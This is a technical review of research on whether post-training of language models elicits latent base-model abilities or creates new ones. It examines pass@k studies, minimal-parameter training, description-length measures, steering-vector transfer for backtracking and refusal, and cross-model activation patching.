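Training nearly tripled the model's success rate on single attempts at the competition problems but reduced the number it could solve at all. On the 2024 AIME, a hard school competition with 30 problems, the base model solved 23 at least once, and a trained version solved 19 of those and no others.

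These results support reuse, though less uniformly than the summary suggests. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms, and on MATH500 all six gave a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model. On the competition problems, three were slightly higher and three lower. The comparison also put the base models at a disadvantage by giving them no worked examples.

A more serious objection is that with a large k, a model can succeed by lucky guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting any given answer and would "solve" about 19 of the 30 problems on average. To check for this, Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that the base model could sometimes guess without reasoning, which left 18. They then read every solution to the hardest ones that the models still solved. The base model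 had at least one sound solution for five problems out of six, excluding one ambiguous case, and the trained model for four out of six. On hard problems from GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25 and the trained model for 23 out of 25. The base models were therefore doing more than guessing, but these checks cover only a few dozen problems.

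*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. On this measure, the trained models do better than the base models at every k. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that training only narrows what a model can do, but it is compatible with the narrower finding that base models produce some sound solutions to nearly all the problems in question.

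Others argue that the result depends on the subject and the training. According to *The Invisible Leash* (2025), Liu and colleagues think the pattern holds only in areas where the base model was already well trained. On this view, which is associated with the prolonged training method ProRL, reinforcement learning can substantially extend reasoning in other areas. *The Invisible Leash* itself concludes that current training mostly preserves the base model's range of solutions. If Liu and colleagues are right, mathematics is a poor place to look for new abilities, because base models are already trained on so much of it.

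In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. But their method also trains the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 carefully chosen problems in each of three rounds, so the gain doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone. The gain fits Yue and colleagues' finding that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning had a consistently higher pass@k than its base model. At least three of the five starting models had also already been post-trained.

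A more detailed reward might remove the need for a teacher's solutions. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained an instruction-tuned model on one AIME problem, which asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The model's success rate rose from 3.9% to 10.2% when only the final answer earned a reward, and to 92.2% when intermediate steps also earned rewards. The model could already solve the problem occasionally, since a 3.9% success rate gives a 99% chance of solving it within 128 attempts. The experiment therefore shows that detailed rewards help a great deal with rare behaviour, but not that they produce behaviour the model never had. Clay and colleagues take the result as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach new behaviour, but a version of the model that they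 had trained to avoid the answer stayed at 0% with either reward.

This problem also shows why pass@k can't settle a claim about mechanisms. One way to solve it is to factor the equation into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y) = 0, count 51 pairs on one line and 67 on the other, and subtract the one they share, which gives 117. Another is to go through the values of x one by one. A base model might reach 117 by trial and error and a trained model by factoring, and pass@k would not distinguish them. Training could also raise pass@256 without adding a mechanism, by making an existing one work once in a hundred attempts instead of once in a hundred thousand.

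Yue and colleagues looked for the reasoning itself in the base model by measuring perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × sum of log P(token))

where T is the number of tokens. The base model found the trained model's solutions about as predictable as the more typical of its own. This analysis used only two problems, and an average over a long solution can hide a decisive step. If one token in a 1,000-token solution had a probability of 1 in 10,000, it would raise the perplexity by less than 1%. Checking the probability of each important step separately would be more informative.

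### Can behaviour be "accessible" without a sampling budget?

Li and Liu define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can practically produce under finite budgets, including limits on sampling and on how far training may move it from the base model. In their terms, elicitation makes behaviours within this set more reliable, and creation enlarges the set.

Li and Liu divide behaviours into four regimes. Some behaviours are already common, and some are rare but appear with enough samples. Others lie behind a "barrier", a series of unlikely intermediate steps that the model would have to get through, as in a long proof. The last regime contains behaviours to which the base model gives zero probability. In principle this regime is nearly empty, because the final step of a language model gives every token some probability, which makes every text possible. The definition therefore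 needs a budget.

The choice of budget can change the verdict on the same training run. Suppose training raises a behaviour's rate from 0.1% to 50%, and a behaviour counts as accessible if it has a 95% chance of appearing at least once within a budget of n samples. The lowest accessible rate is then about 3/n, by the same calculation as before.

| Samples allowed | Lowest accessible rate | Verdict on the training |
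|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Creation |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Creation |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Elicitation |

Li and Liu accept that the regimes depend on the base model, the decoding policy, the evaluation signal and the compute budget. Their distinction is still useful if researchers state these conditions, but "the base model could not do this" is neither true nor false until they are specified.

Nucleus sampling gives some texts a probability of exactly zero, but using it to avoid the budget would only replace one arbitrary choice with another, the sampling threshold. A text that is impossible at a top-p of 0.95 may be possible at 0.99.

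A better test for novelty claims is whether the behaviour depends on the right feature of the input, which for refusal is whether the request is harmful. A base model that refuses 0.3% of harmful requests and 0.01% of harmless ones refuses harmful requests 30 times as often. This ratio depends on the model, the prompts and the sampling settings, but not on the number of samples, although measuring it accurately may take many. A model that refuses 0.3% of both kinds of request would have a ratio of 1, even though its refusals of harmful requests would be just as easy to sample.

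### How little training is enough?

Light training can reveal a capability that is too weak for sampling to detect. If a very small change to the base model produces the behaviour, most of the mechanism was probably there already.

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, froze all the weights of four models and used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer, which they added to the activations at every token. For Llama 3.1 8B, they trained about 131,000 numbers, compared with the model's eight billion weights. The base version's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 1.1% to 70.4%, compared with 76.5% when they trained every weight. A small Qwen base model rose from 1.5% to 51.4% on the harder MATH problems, better than the 44.5% from full training.

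The starting scores make these gains look larger than they are, because Sinii and colleagues gave credit only for answers in "boxed" notation. A base model that solved a problem but wrote the answer plainly would have scored zero on it. Some of the improvement probably came from learning the notation, and the experiment doesn't separate this from better reasoning.

*Label-free steering* (2026) trains a similar set of about 100,000 numbers without using correct answers. The reward for each attempt depends on whether it agrees with the majority of the model's own attempts. The method works on text and carries over to reasoning about images and sound. Since the only feedback comes from the model's own answers, the model has no outside source to learn how to solve the problems from.

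Even smaller updates can work. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 13 adjustable numbers (26 bytes) and reached 91% on GSM8K. They give two different starting scores for the model, 76% and 88.2%, so the gain was either 15 points or about 3. The results are clearer on a set of six benchmarks, where training 196 numbers raised average accuracy from 40.3% to 53.2%, or 87% of the gain from training all 7.6 billion weights.

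That model had already been through post-training. In a Qwen base model specialised in mathematics, training 196 numbers recovered only 29% of the full gain, although training 392 recovered 70%. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to perform as well. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They also suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that training changed its style, for instance by making its answers longer.

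*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could recover up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version. The random choice makes this particularly good evidence of reuse. If the model had lacked a particular connection, the few weights chosen would probably not have been the ones needed to build it.

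### What a tiny update can still add

Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies skills the base model already had. But they reach this conclusion by assuming that an added vector can only amplify existing features, not create new ones, which is close to the claim in question. Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the kind of update.

In the schematic refusal mechanism, a model given a suitable prompt refuses if w × h − s > 1, where h is the harm signal, w is its readout, and s is the push against refusing. Adding a constant vector acts like changing s, without changing h or w. Suppose the readout is weak (w = 0.5) and training changes s from 0 to −0.6. The score of a harmful request (h = 1) rises from 0.5 to 1.1, so the model refuses, while the score of a harmless request (h = 0) rises only from 0 to 0.6. With no readout (w = 0), the same change gives both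 requests a score of 0.6, and no constant vector can make the model refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones.

By this reasoning, a constant vector that produces selective behaviour is good evidence that the base model already had some connection. This is less clear-cut in real networks, because later layers can respond to the same vector differently on different inputs. The vector might activate a pathway that was previously inactive, but the weights along that pathway would still come from pretraining. Vectors trained together at every layer may be able to do more than this. Training them in the same way on a very early pretraining checkpoint would be a useful control. If they also worked on that checkpoint, their success in the finished base model would be weak evidence about what it had learned in pretraining.

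Changing weights is different, because even a tiny change can add a connection. If a harm direction a and a refusal direction b already exist, the update

W′ = W + w × b × aᵀ

makes the layer write w units of refusal for each unit of harm it reads. Given the two directions, the new connection requires only one number, w. Picking out the pair takes some information too. With a million possible input directions and a million possible output directions there are 10¹² pairs, and it takes about 40 bits to specify one. Thirteen numbers of 16 bits each hold 208 bits, enough in principle to specify five such connections.

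The update that Morris and colleagues used is more constrained than this. Its 13 numbers set the strengths of fixed random changes, which act through the most prominent directions of each existing weight matrix, so the update can't target an arbitrary pair of directions. The small count limits how many values training could adjust, but the numbers can be shared across layers, so a few of them can alter many parts of the model at once.

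A tiny update is therefore strong evidence against a new representation of a complex concept, which would presumably take far more than 208 bits. It is much weaker evidence against a new connection between two representations the base model already had. The refusal case concerns such a connection, as do many of the most interesting novelty claims.

### Measuring how much training adds

The number of trained parameters gives only an upper limit on what the training added. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a more direct measure. As the model trains on each example for the first time, they record how many bits of surprise the correct label causes before the update. From the total they subtract the surprise that the finished model would have on the same number of new examples:

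excess description length = (total surprise during first exposure) − n × (average surprise of the finished model on new examples)

The result estimates how much generally useful information the model absorbed from the training data. Imagine two models that learn a yes-or-no task from 1,000 examples. Both begin at chance, with a loss of 1 bit per label, and end at 0.1 bits. The first reaches 0.1 bits after ten examples, so its total is 10 + 99 = 109 bits. Subtracting the 100 bits it would have accumulated at 0.1 bits per label throughout leaves an excess of 9 bits. The second averages 0.6 bits over its first 800 examples and 0.1 bits after that, so its total is 500 bits and its excess is 400. The first model probably had the skill in some form before training, while the second had to learn it.

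*Bits That Count* applies this measure to language models and finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform at a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to elicit much of the model's maximum performance.

Like the parameter count, this measure cannot distinguish a new mechanism from a strengthened one. Nine bits could strengthen an existing connection or select a new one from a few hundred candidates. Donoway and colleagues define the measure by how much predictions improve, and say explicitly that it does not measure information at the level of representations. It also depends on the training algorithm and includes learning the answer format, so the model should be familiar with the format before the measurement starts.

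### When light training fails too

A failure of reinforcement learning often adds nothing to a failure of sampling, because the two share a cause. A common method samples a group of answers to each prompt and adjusts the model according to

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. As Cai and colleagues point out, if every answer in the group fails, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from that prompt. With a success rate of 0.3% and groups of eight, only about one group in 42 contains a success.

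Clay and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training models to produce a particular film quotation, rewarding only the complete quotation. One model produced it in 3.5% of samples before training and 99.9% afterwards. Another went from 0.5% to 10%. A third never produced it in 10,000 samples before training, and still never did afterwards. This third result shows that the training had no successes to reinforce, but it isn't evidence of anything further about what the model contained.

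Partial credit makes failure more informative because it can show progress that a count of correct final answers would miss. In the AIME experiment, the model that had learned to avoid the answer was trained with rewards for intermediate steps. It still never gave the answer, but its average reward rose to about 0.6, so it had evidently recovered some of the steps.

Training on written demonstrations doesn't require the model to succeed first, so it can find mechanisms that reinforcement learning misses, but its failures are also ambiguous. According to *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, training on 29 examples of another model's reasoning was enough to bring out substantial reasoning ability in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting such examples. The smaller models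 may have lacked the ability, or they may have had a weaker version that 29 examples were too few to bring out.

Increasing the amount of training can help separate these explanations. Suppose a small update fails to produce the behaviour, although updates of the same size reliably bring out other skills of similar difficulty that the base model is known to have. If a much larger update does produce it, and the model absorbs far more information in the process, the base model probably lacked something substantial. This could be the harm signal, the readout or both. If a probe finds the signal in the base model, the missing part is more likely to be the readout.

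## What does it show when a steering vector works in one model and not the other?

Steering is a more direct way than probing to test whether a base model has a readout for a signal. A researcher takes a vector from one model, adds it to the activations of the other, and checks whether the behaviour appears. If a vector from the base model produces the behaviour in the fine-tuned model, the base model probably has a representation that the fine-tuned model can use. If the same vector has no effect in the base model, the base model may lack the readout, but the null result could have several other explanations.

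### Computing the vector

The usual method is the difference of means, which Arditi and colleagues used to find their refusal direction. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, applied a version of it to backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". Their vector is

v = mean(activations shortly before backtracking) − mean(activations at all sampled positions)

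Subtracting the mean of all positions, instead of only those without backtracking, changes only the vector's length. If a fraction q of the positions come before backtracking, the vector v is (1 − q) times the one obtained by subtracting the mean of the other positions. Backtracking occurs in fewer than 2% of sentences, so the two vectors are nearly identical here.

Averaging cancels what varies between examples and keeps what they share, including features unrelated to the behaviour. If the sentences before backtracking tend to sound tentative, v will partly represent tentative prose.

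A vector can also fail because it is a poor estimate of the concept's direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces most failures to examples whose activation differences point in inconsistent directions. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) starts from the related hypothesis that steering works better when the two sets of activations are further apart. The base model may separate a concept less cleanly than the fine-tuned model does, and so yield a worse vector.

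### Two sources and two recipients

The vector can come from either model and be applied to either, so there are four experiments. In the column headings below, the arrow points from the model that supplies the vector to the model that receives it.

| Base → base | Base → tuned | Tuned → base | Tuned → tuned | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | Works | Both models have the representation and a readout for it |
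| Fails | Works | Fails | Works | Both have the representation, but the base model's readout is missing or weak |
| Fails | Fails | Works | Works | The base model has a readout, but the sampled text did not produce the representation in it |
| Works | Fails | Fails | Works | Each model has its own representation, with its own readout |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Works | The mechanism is new, or the search failed in the base model |

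The "tuned → tuned" experiment is the positive control. We would expect the pattern in the second row if fine-tuning connected an existing signal to a new response. The third row resembles Laubrock's result for OLMo 2, where the base model's upper layers made good use of activations that its own lower layers did not produce.

Real results are matters of degree. As in the schematic refusal mechanism, suppose a model backtracks when w × h > 1, where w is the strength of the readout, and the vector raises the signal h from 0 to α. Steering then causes backtracking when α is above 0.5 in the fine-tuned model, where w = 2, and when α is above 2 in the base model, where w = 0.5. A researcher who steers both models at α = 1 will see backtracking only in the fine-tuned model, as in the second row of the table, even though the base model also has the readout at a quarter of the strength.

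### Backtracking in Llama 3.1 8B

Ward and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of it fine-tuned to imitate the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek R1. They had the distilled model write out its reasoning on 300 prompts and used GPT-4o to mark the sentences where the distilled model backtracked. They then ran both models on these texts and computed a vector from each model's activations at layer 10.

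The best vectors came from about 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence, and they worked better than vectors taken from the backtracking itself. The model has not yet written "Wait" at those earlier tokens, so these vectors are more likely to reflect something that leads to backtracking than the words used to express it.

The vector derived from the base model made the reasoning model backtrack about as effectively as the reasoning model's own vector did, but neither vector made the base model backtrack. These results match the second row of the table. Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed a representation the base model already had.

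The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. A better baseline for this figure than chance would be the similarity between the two models' vectors for some other kind of sentence. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, but these vectors come from the same text and two closely related networks, so almost any pair of matching vectors might be similar.

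The steering results have better controls. In the reasoning model, Ward and colleagues compared the backtracking vector with the overall mean activation, random Gaussian noise, amplifying the existing activations, and vectors from sentences that make deductions or set up the problem. The backtracking vector clearly had more effect than any of these. It also doesn't work by directly promoting words like "wait". When they projected the base-derived layer-10 vector onto the model's output vocabulary, it did not significantly favour "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did, but they were worse at producing backtracking.

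Random noise still made the reasoning model write "Wait" noticeably more often, in text that seemed coherent. Perhaps fine-tuning taught the model to reconsider when its activations are unusual. If so, part of any vector's effect could come from the disturbance alone. Ward and colleagues leave this for later work.

They also found the direction active across much of the reasoning model's text, including where no backtracking followed, and some backtracking occurred without it. They suspect it is one of several signals that together trigger the behaviour, and describe their result as mainly an existence proof, from a single reasoning model. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) supports the idea of several signals. It used a crosscoder trained on the same two models and reports a number of latents before "wait" tokens that affect how the reasoning continues.

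### What the base model was reading

The base model's activations came from text that the reasoning model had written. This makes the comparison between the two models fair, but it limits what the base-derived vector shows. The base model's activations evidently differ between passages that come before backtracking and other passages when it reads them. It might never produce the same activations while writing its own solutions, which presumably contain little backtracking.

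The labels also came from the reasoning model, because the average is taken over the places where that model went on to backtrack. The base model may represent hesitant prose, or an argument that is going badly, without any tendency to respond to either. Earlier uses of "Wait" in the same text could also have made it predict more of them. Each of these would count as reuse of a representation, but they differ in how much of the backtracking mechanism the base model would already have.

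A useful follow-up would be to compute the vector from text by other writers, such as human solutions in which the writer notices an error. If that vector also made the reasoning model backtrack, the base model's representation would capture something more general than the reasoning model's style.

### How strong is the null result in the base model?

The claim that fine-tuning added a readout depends on the two failures in the base model, but the experiment was less suited to detecting a readout there. Ward and colleagues chose the token positions and compared all 32 layers by measuring effects in the reasoning model. A base model with a weaker readout, or one at a different layer, could easily have shown no effect at these settings. Even in the reasoning model, the vector worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones.

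The measure could also have missed backtracking in the base model. It is the fraction of words in the output that are "wait" or "hmm", so a base model that backtracked without using either word would score zero. Ward and colleagues checked the measure only on the reasoning model's text. They judged about 83% of the sentences it picked out to be real backtracking. Without steering, it found 65% of the sentences that GPT-4o labeled as backtracking.

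Several changes would make the null result more informative. The researcher could repeat the search over layers and positions in the base model, raise the steering strength until the text breaks down, and measure the probability of "Wait" directly at the start of each sentence. The researcher could also have the base model continue a half-finished solution from the reasoning model, so that the mechanism, if present, would have a suitable input. Finally, the researcher could use another vector, known to steer the base model at layer 10, as a positive control.

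### Steering a base model towards reasoning

A second line of work seems to contradict the null result. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) steered base models and closed much of their accuracy gap with reasoning models. They conclude that base models can already perform the steps of reasoning and that training mainly teaches a model when to use each one.

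They use a very small dictionary to sort a reasoning model's sentences into roughly 10 to 20 categories, such as restating the question or checking a result. They then train a steering vector in the base model for each category. In a version revised in 2026, they train the vectors at positions where the base model's top prediction differs from the token the reasoning model wrote, adjusting them to make that token more likely. When the base model later solves a new problem, the reasoning model processes the same text, and its activations determine which vector to add.

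The best result in the first version came from Qwen2.5-32B, steered with the help of the reasoning model QwQ-32B. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the base model scored 63.4%, the steered model 84.4% and the reasoning model 86.4%, so steering closed 91% of the gap. In the revised version, steering closed about 76% of the gap for reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, but only about 11% for distilled ones.

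Ward's pair is one of the distilled pairs. The first version reported that steering closed 56.1% of this pair's gap on GSM8K and 3.5% on MATH500. In the revised version, the figures on three benchmarks ranged from −5.5% to 1.2%. So a more powerful method also achieved essentially nothing on the pair where Ward and colleagues failed to make the base model backtrack. This fits Yue and colleagues' contrast between distillation and reinforcement learning.

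The two experiments also ask different things of the base model:

| | Ward and colleagues | Venhoff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the vector | Average activations on fixed text | Training in the base model to produce a desired output |
| Behaviour | Backtracking | A range of reasoning steps |
| When to steer | Throughout generation | When the reasoning model's activations indicate a category |
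| Measure of success | Frequency of "wait" and "hmm" | Correct answers |

Training a vector can find any direction the base model responds to, whereas a difference of means is fixed by the text used to compute it. The base model could therefore have a readout for backtracking along a direction that Ward's vectors missed. The benchmark scores don't test this, because the categories used most often in the Llama pair were restating the question and doing arithmetic. Training a vector specifically for backtracking in base Llama would be a better test.

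One worked example shows that evidence of backtracking can depend on the measure. The problem is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when |ax² + bx + c| is at most 1 for every x from 0 to 1. A steered Qwen2.5-32B first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, tried specific values, and found the correct answer of 17 with a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1. The unsteered model answered incorrectly. The steered solution looks like backtracking in a base model, although a different base model from Ward's. Ward's measure would have scored it zero because it contains neither "wait" nor "hmm".

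### How much did the reasoning model contribute?

Venhoff and colleagues changed none of the base model's weights, but the revised version of their method adds a small network that reads the model's activations and sets how strongly each steering vector is applied. For Llama, the network's first layer alone has about two million weights, 16 times as many parameters as Sinii and colleagues trained in their steering vectors. A network that reads one pattern and adds another in response could supply the kind of connection that the base model is claimed to lack.

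The reasoning model also contributes information. Choosing among 15 categories can convey up to 3.9 bits per steered token, so steering 12% of a 1,000-token solution can convey up to about 470 bits. Nothing suggests that these choices encode answers, and Venhoff and colleagues argue that 15 vectors could not produce suitable text for hundreds of different problems by favouring particular tokens. But the choices can still steer the solution towards a step that the base model would not have recognised as useful. In the first version, the reasoning model had even more influence because it also picked the best of several candidate tokens produced at different steering settings.

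Ablations in the first version indicate how much each part mattered for Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B on MATH500:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4% |
| General vector only | 76.8% |
| General vector plus random directions | 77.2% |
| General vector plus categories chosen at random | 77.8% |
| Full method | 84.4% |

The general vector is trained on random samples of the reasoning model's text to capture what the samples have in common, and it accounts for 13.4 of the 21 points gained. Choosing the right category at the right time adds 6.6 points over choosing at random. The claim that reasoning models learn "when" is based mostly on this 6.6-point difference, because the general vector involves no choice of category.

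This is still considerable evidence of reuse in models trained by reinforcement learning. When the base model gets help choosing the next kind of step, it usually carries out that step well enough to reach the answer. The results do not show that the base model has any mechanism for choosing the step, which Venhoff and colleagues think is what training adds.

### Refusal in base models

Researchers have been making such comparisons longest for refusal. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that four base models already expressed the refusal directions of the corresponding chat models. They measured the cosine similarity between the base models' activations and those directions, but did not intervene on the base models. They also cautioned that the name "refusal direction" describes the direction's function rather than its meaning. In a base model, the direction could simply represent harm.

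Some base models do refuse, however. In tests by Du, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B began its answer with a typical refusal phrase for 21 of 100 harmful requests and for 1 of 100 harmless ones. The difference is large enough to suggest some connection between harm and refusal before post-training.

One explanation is that recent pretraining data contain conversations with chatbots. A comment in the online discussion of *base llms refuse too* describes a check on Pythia 12B, whose training data are public. The model refused 13% of harmful requests in a simple dialogue format, though it often produced nonsense. When the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant, the model refused all of them, often by claiming to be incapable. The comment gives no figure for harmless requests, so these refusals may not have depended on whether the request was harmful.

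Du also transferred vectors between the base model, a version with only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and Meta's fully post-trained Instruct version. The table shows how often each model refused harmless requests after Du added a refusal vector. A dash marks a combination missing from Du's results.

| Source of the vector | Added to base | Added to SFT | Added to Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1% | 1% | 0% |
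| Base | 59% | 85% | 8% |
| SFT | — | 100% | 98% |
| Instruct | — | — | 100% |

Du concludes that the refusal direction transfers poorly from base to post-trained models. That describes the Instruct model well, but the base vector worked in the SFT model on 85% of harmless requests. Anyone who compared only the base and SFT models would probably have concluded that post-training kept the mechanism. On harmful requests, removing the base direction had almost no effect on either post-trained model. This is weak evidence about the SFT model, because removing even its own direction reduced refusals only from 99% to 79%.

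The base vector works in the SFT model and the SFT vector works in the Instruct model, so it is odd that the base vector fails in the Instruct model. The vectors' lengths may be part of the explanation. Du added each vector at its original length, and a base model that separates harmful from harmless requests less sharply would yield a shorter vector. If so, scaling up the base vector might raise the 8%. Testing several strengths would show whether the direction is ineffective in the Instruct model or only works at a higher strength.

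Truthfulness is a good comparison because Du ran similar experiments on the same models. A vector separating true statements from false ones can make a model change its answer from "TRUE" to "FALSE" or back. Du scored the effect as a share of the largest possible change. When applied to the Instruct model on statements about cities, the model's own vector scored 0.88 and the base model's vector scored 0.90. Across six sets of statements and both post-trained models, the base model's vector scored at most 0.03 below the post-trained model's own. Post-training therefore did not rotate the whole activation space, which makes a specific change to refusal more plausible.

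To study factual knowledge, Du patched activations between base and post-trained models. Patching from base to post-trained almost always worked, but the reverse often failed. Du interprets this to mean that post-training preserved the old representations of facts and added new ones that the base model cannot use.

### Why a transfer can fail

A failed transfer supports the claim of a missing readout only if the researcher has ruled out more ordinary explanations:

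| Possible explanation | A way to check |
|---|---|
| Wrong layer or token position | Repeat the search in the receiving model |
| Wrong strength | Increase it until the model's text deteriorates |
| Poorly estimated vector | Test the vector in the model it came from |
| Rotated representation | Try the receiving model's own vector, or a translated one |
| Information not encoded along one direction | Compare a linear probe with a more flexible one |

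Testing the receiving model with its own vector is an especially useful check. If that vector works and the other model's does not, the receiving model has a readout, and the two models' representations probably differ. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) makes this comparison for vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning. In three model families, vectors trained on the instruction-tuned model gave the base model 28% to 38% of the improvement that its own vectors gave. A test that recorded only success or failure could have counted this partial transfer as either.

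If the two models' representations differ by a rotation, a learned map can correct for it. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) does this for models of different sizes. But the map has to be learned from ordinary text rather than examples of the behaviour, because otherwise the map itself might link the signal to the response.

Steering can fail even when the model clearly encodes the concept. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes five groups of factual concepts that a flexible probe could recover from the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B. The directions separating them did not line up with the model's output vocabulary, and steering had no effect. Steering does not strictly require this alignment, since Ward's layer-10 vector worked without it, presumably because later layers transformed the vector. A failure at one layer may just mean that the difference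 of means is the wrong tool there.

### What a successful transfer leaves open

A successful transfer shows that adding a direction can produce the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction. In Du's base model, for example, adding the model's refusal vector raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%, but removing that direction lowered refusals of harmful requests only from 21% to 17%, which could be chance with 100 requests. Either the model's own refusals depended mostly on something else, or other pathways compensated for the loss.

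The added vector may also be much larger than the model's natural changes in activation. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) studied such vectors, each meant to make a model perform a particular task, and compared them with other vectors of the same length. In a Llama model, the task's own vector had an effect of 0.82 on a normalised scale, and four alternatives ranged from −0.32 to 0.09. In a Qwen model, the task's own vector scored 0.54, but three vectors built for comparison scored between 0.61 and 0.67. A random direction scored 0.18, so a researcher who used only random directions as controls would have wrongly concluded that the effect was specific to the task.

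Another test in the same work changed which output label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse with them, as it should have if the vector had changed how the model interpreted the task. An equivalent test for refusal would ask the model to refuse with an arbitrary code word. If the vector still produced "I'm sorry", it would be acting on the wording of refusals rather than on the decision to refuse.

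## What can ablation and patching settle?

Steering tests how a model responds to a vector that a researcher has computed. Ablation and patching test which of the model's own components a behaviour depends on. Running the same tests on a base model and its fine-tuned version shows whether the behaviour already depended on those components before fine-tuning.

### The same intervention in two models

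The components are usually attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 of them, 32 in each layer. The comparison has three steps:

1. Find the heads that matter in the fine-tuned model, by ablating or patching each one and measuring the change in the output.
2. Intervene on the same heads in the base model. Fine-tuning doesn't rearrange the network, so the fifth head of layer 12 is the same part in both models.
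3. Search the base model from scratch, in case different heads do the work there.

Without the third step, a null result covers only the heads that the fine-tuned model uses.

The second step often requires patching. If a base model never refuses, ablating a head can't make it refuse less, but patching in the right signal could make it start refusing. Measuring logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities, also helps because they can reveal an effect too small to change the answer.

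### Entity tracking and the origin of cross-model patching

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced cross-model activation patching, which copies a component's activations from one model into the same component of another while both read the same text. They wanted to know why training on arithmetic had made Llama-7B better at an unrelated task. Each text in that task says what each of seven boxes contains ("The apple is in Box F") and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". Llama-7B completed 66% of these texts correctly, compared with 14% for guessing. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic scored 82%.

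Prakash and colleagues first searched the base model for a circuit. They replaced the signals between pairs of heads with signals from a scrambled text, and kept the connections whose replacement hurt performance most. The resulting circuit has 72 heads in four groups. Three groups together work out the position of the right object and pass it on, and the fourth uses that position to fetch the object.

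They then ablated every head outside this circuit. Llama-7B still scored 66%, and the two arithmetic models scored 73% and 72%, almost nine-tenths of their full accuracy. Random sets of 72 heads scored about zero.

Independent searches in the arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads, which roughly contained the original 72. The additional heads did the same jobs as the original ones. Fine-tuning had therefore brought more heads into an algorithm that the base model already used. The difference in size is approximate because the search ranks heads but doesn't determine how many to include.

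Cross-model patching located the improvement by copying the outputs of attention heads from an arithmetic model into Llama-7B. Copying the outputs of the object-fetching heads raised Llama-7B to the arithmetic model's accuracy. This is limited evidence that the base model could use the improved signal, because these heads write almost directly to the output and the patch therefore supplies something close to a finished answer. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also gave a large improvement, and this is better evidence because Llama-7B's own heads still had to fetch the object.

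Entity tracking was a favourable case for reuse because the base model could already do the task. But claims that a mechanism is new usually concern behaviour that the base model hardly shows.

### Early layers from one model, late layers from the other

A change in the late layers may work on the activations that the base model already produces, or it may depend on changes in the early layers. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, separates these cases by building all four combinations of early and late layers. Let Y(early, late) be the logit of the token that the fine-tuned model prefers minus the logit of the token that the base model prefers. The late layers' effect is then

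with base early layers: Y(base, tuned) − Y(base, base)

with tuned early layers: Y(tuned, tuned) − Y(tuned, base)

and the second effect minus the first is the interaction. An interaction near zero means that the new late layers work equally well on the base model's activations.

The late layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on mathematics, had about the same effect on mathematical prompts with the base model's early layers (3.43 logits) as with OpenMath2's own (3.28). Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned late layers had an average effect of 0.76 logits with the base models' early layers and 2.44 with the tuned models' early layers, so most of the effect depended on changes earlier in the network.

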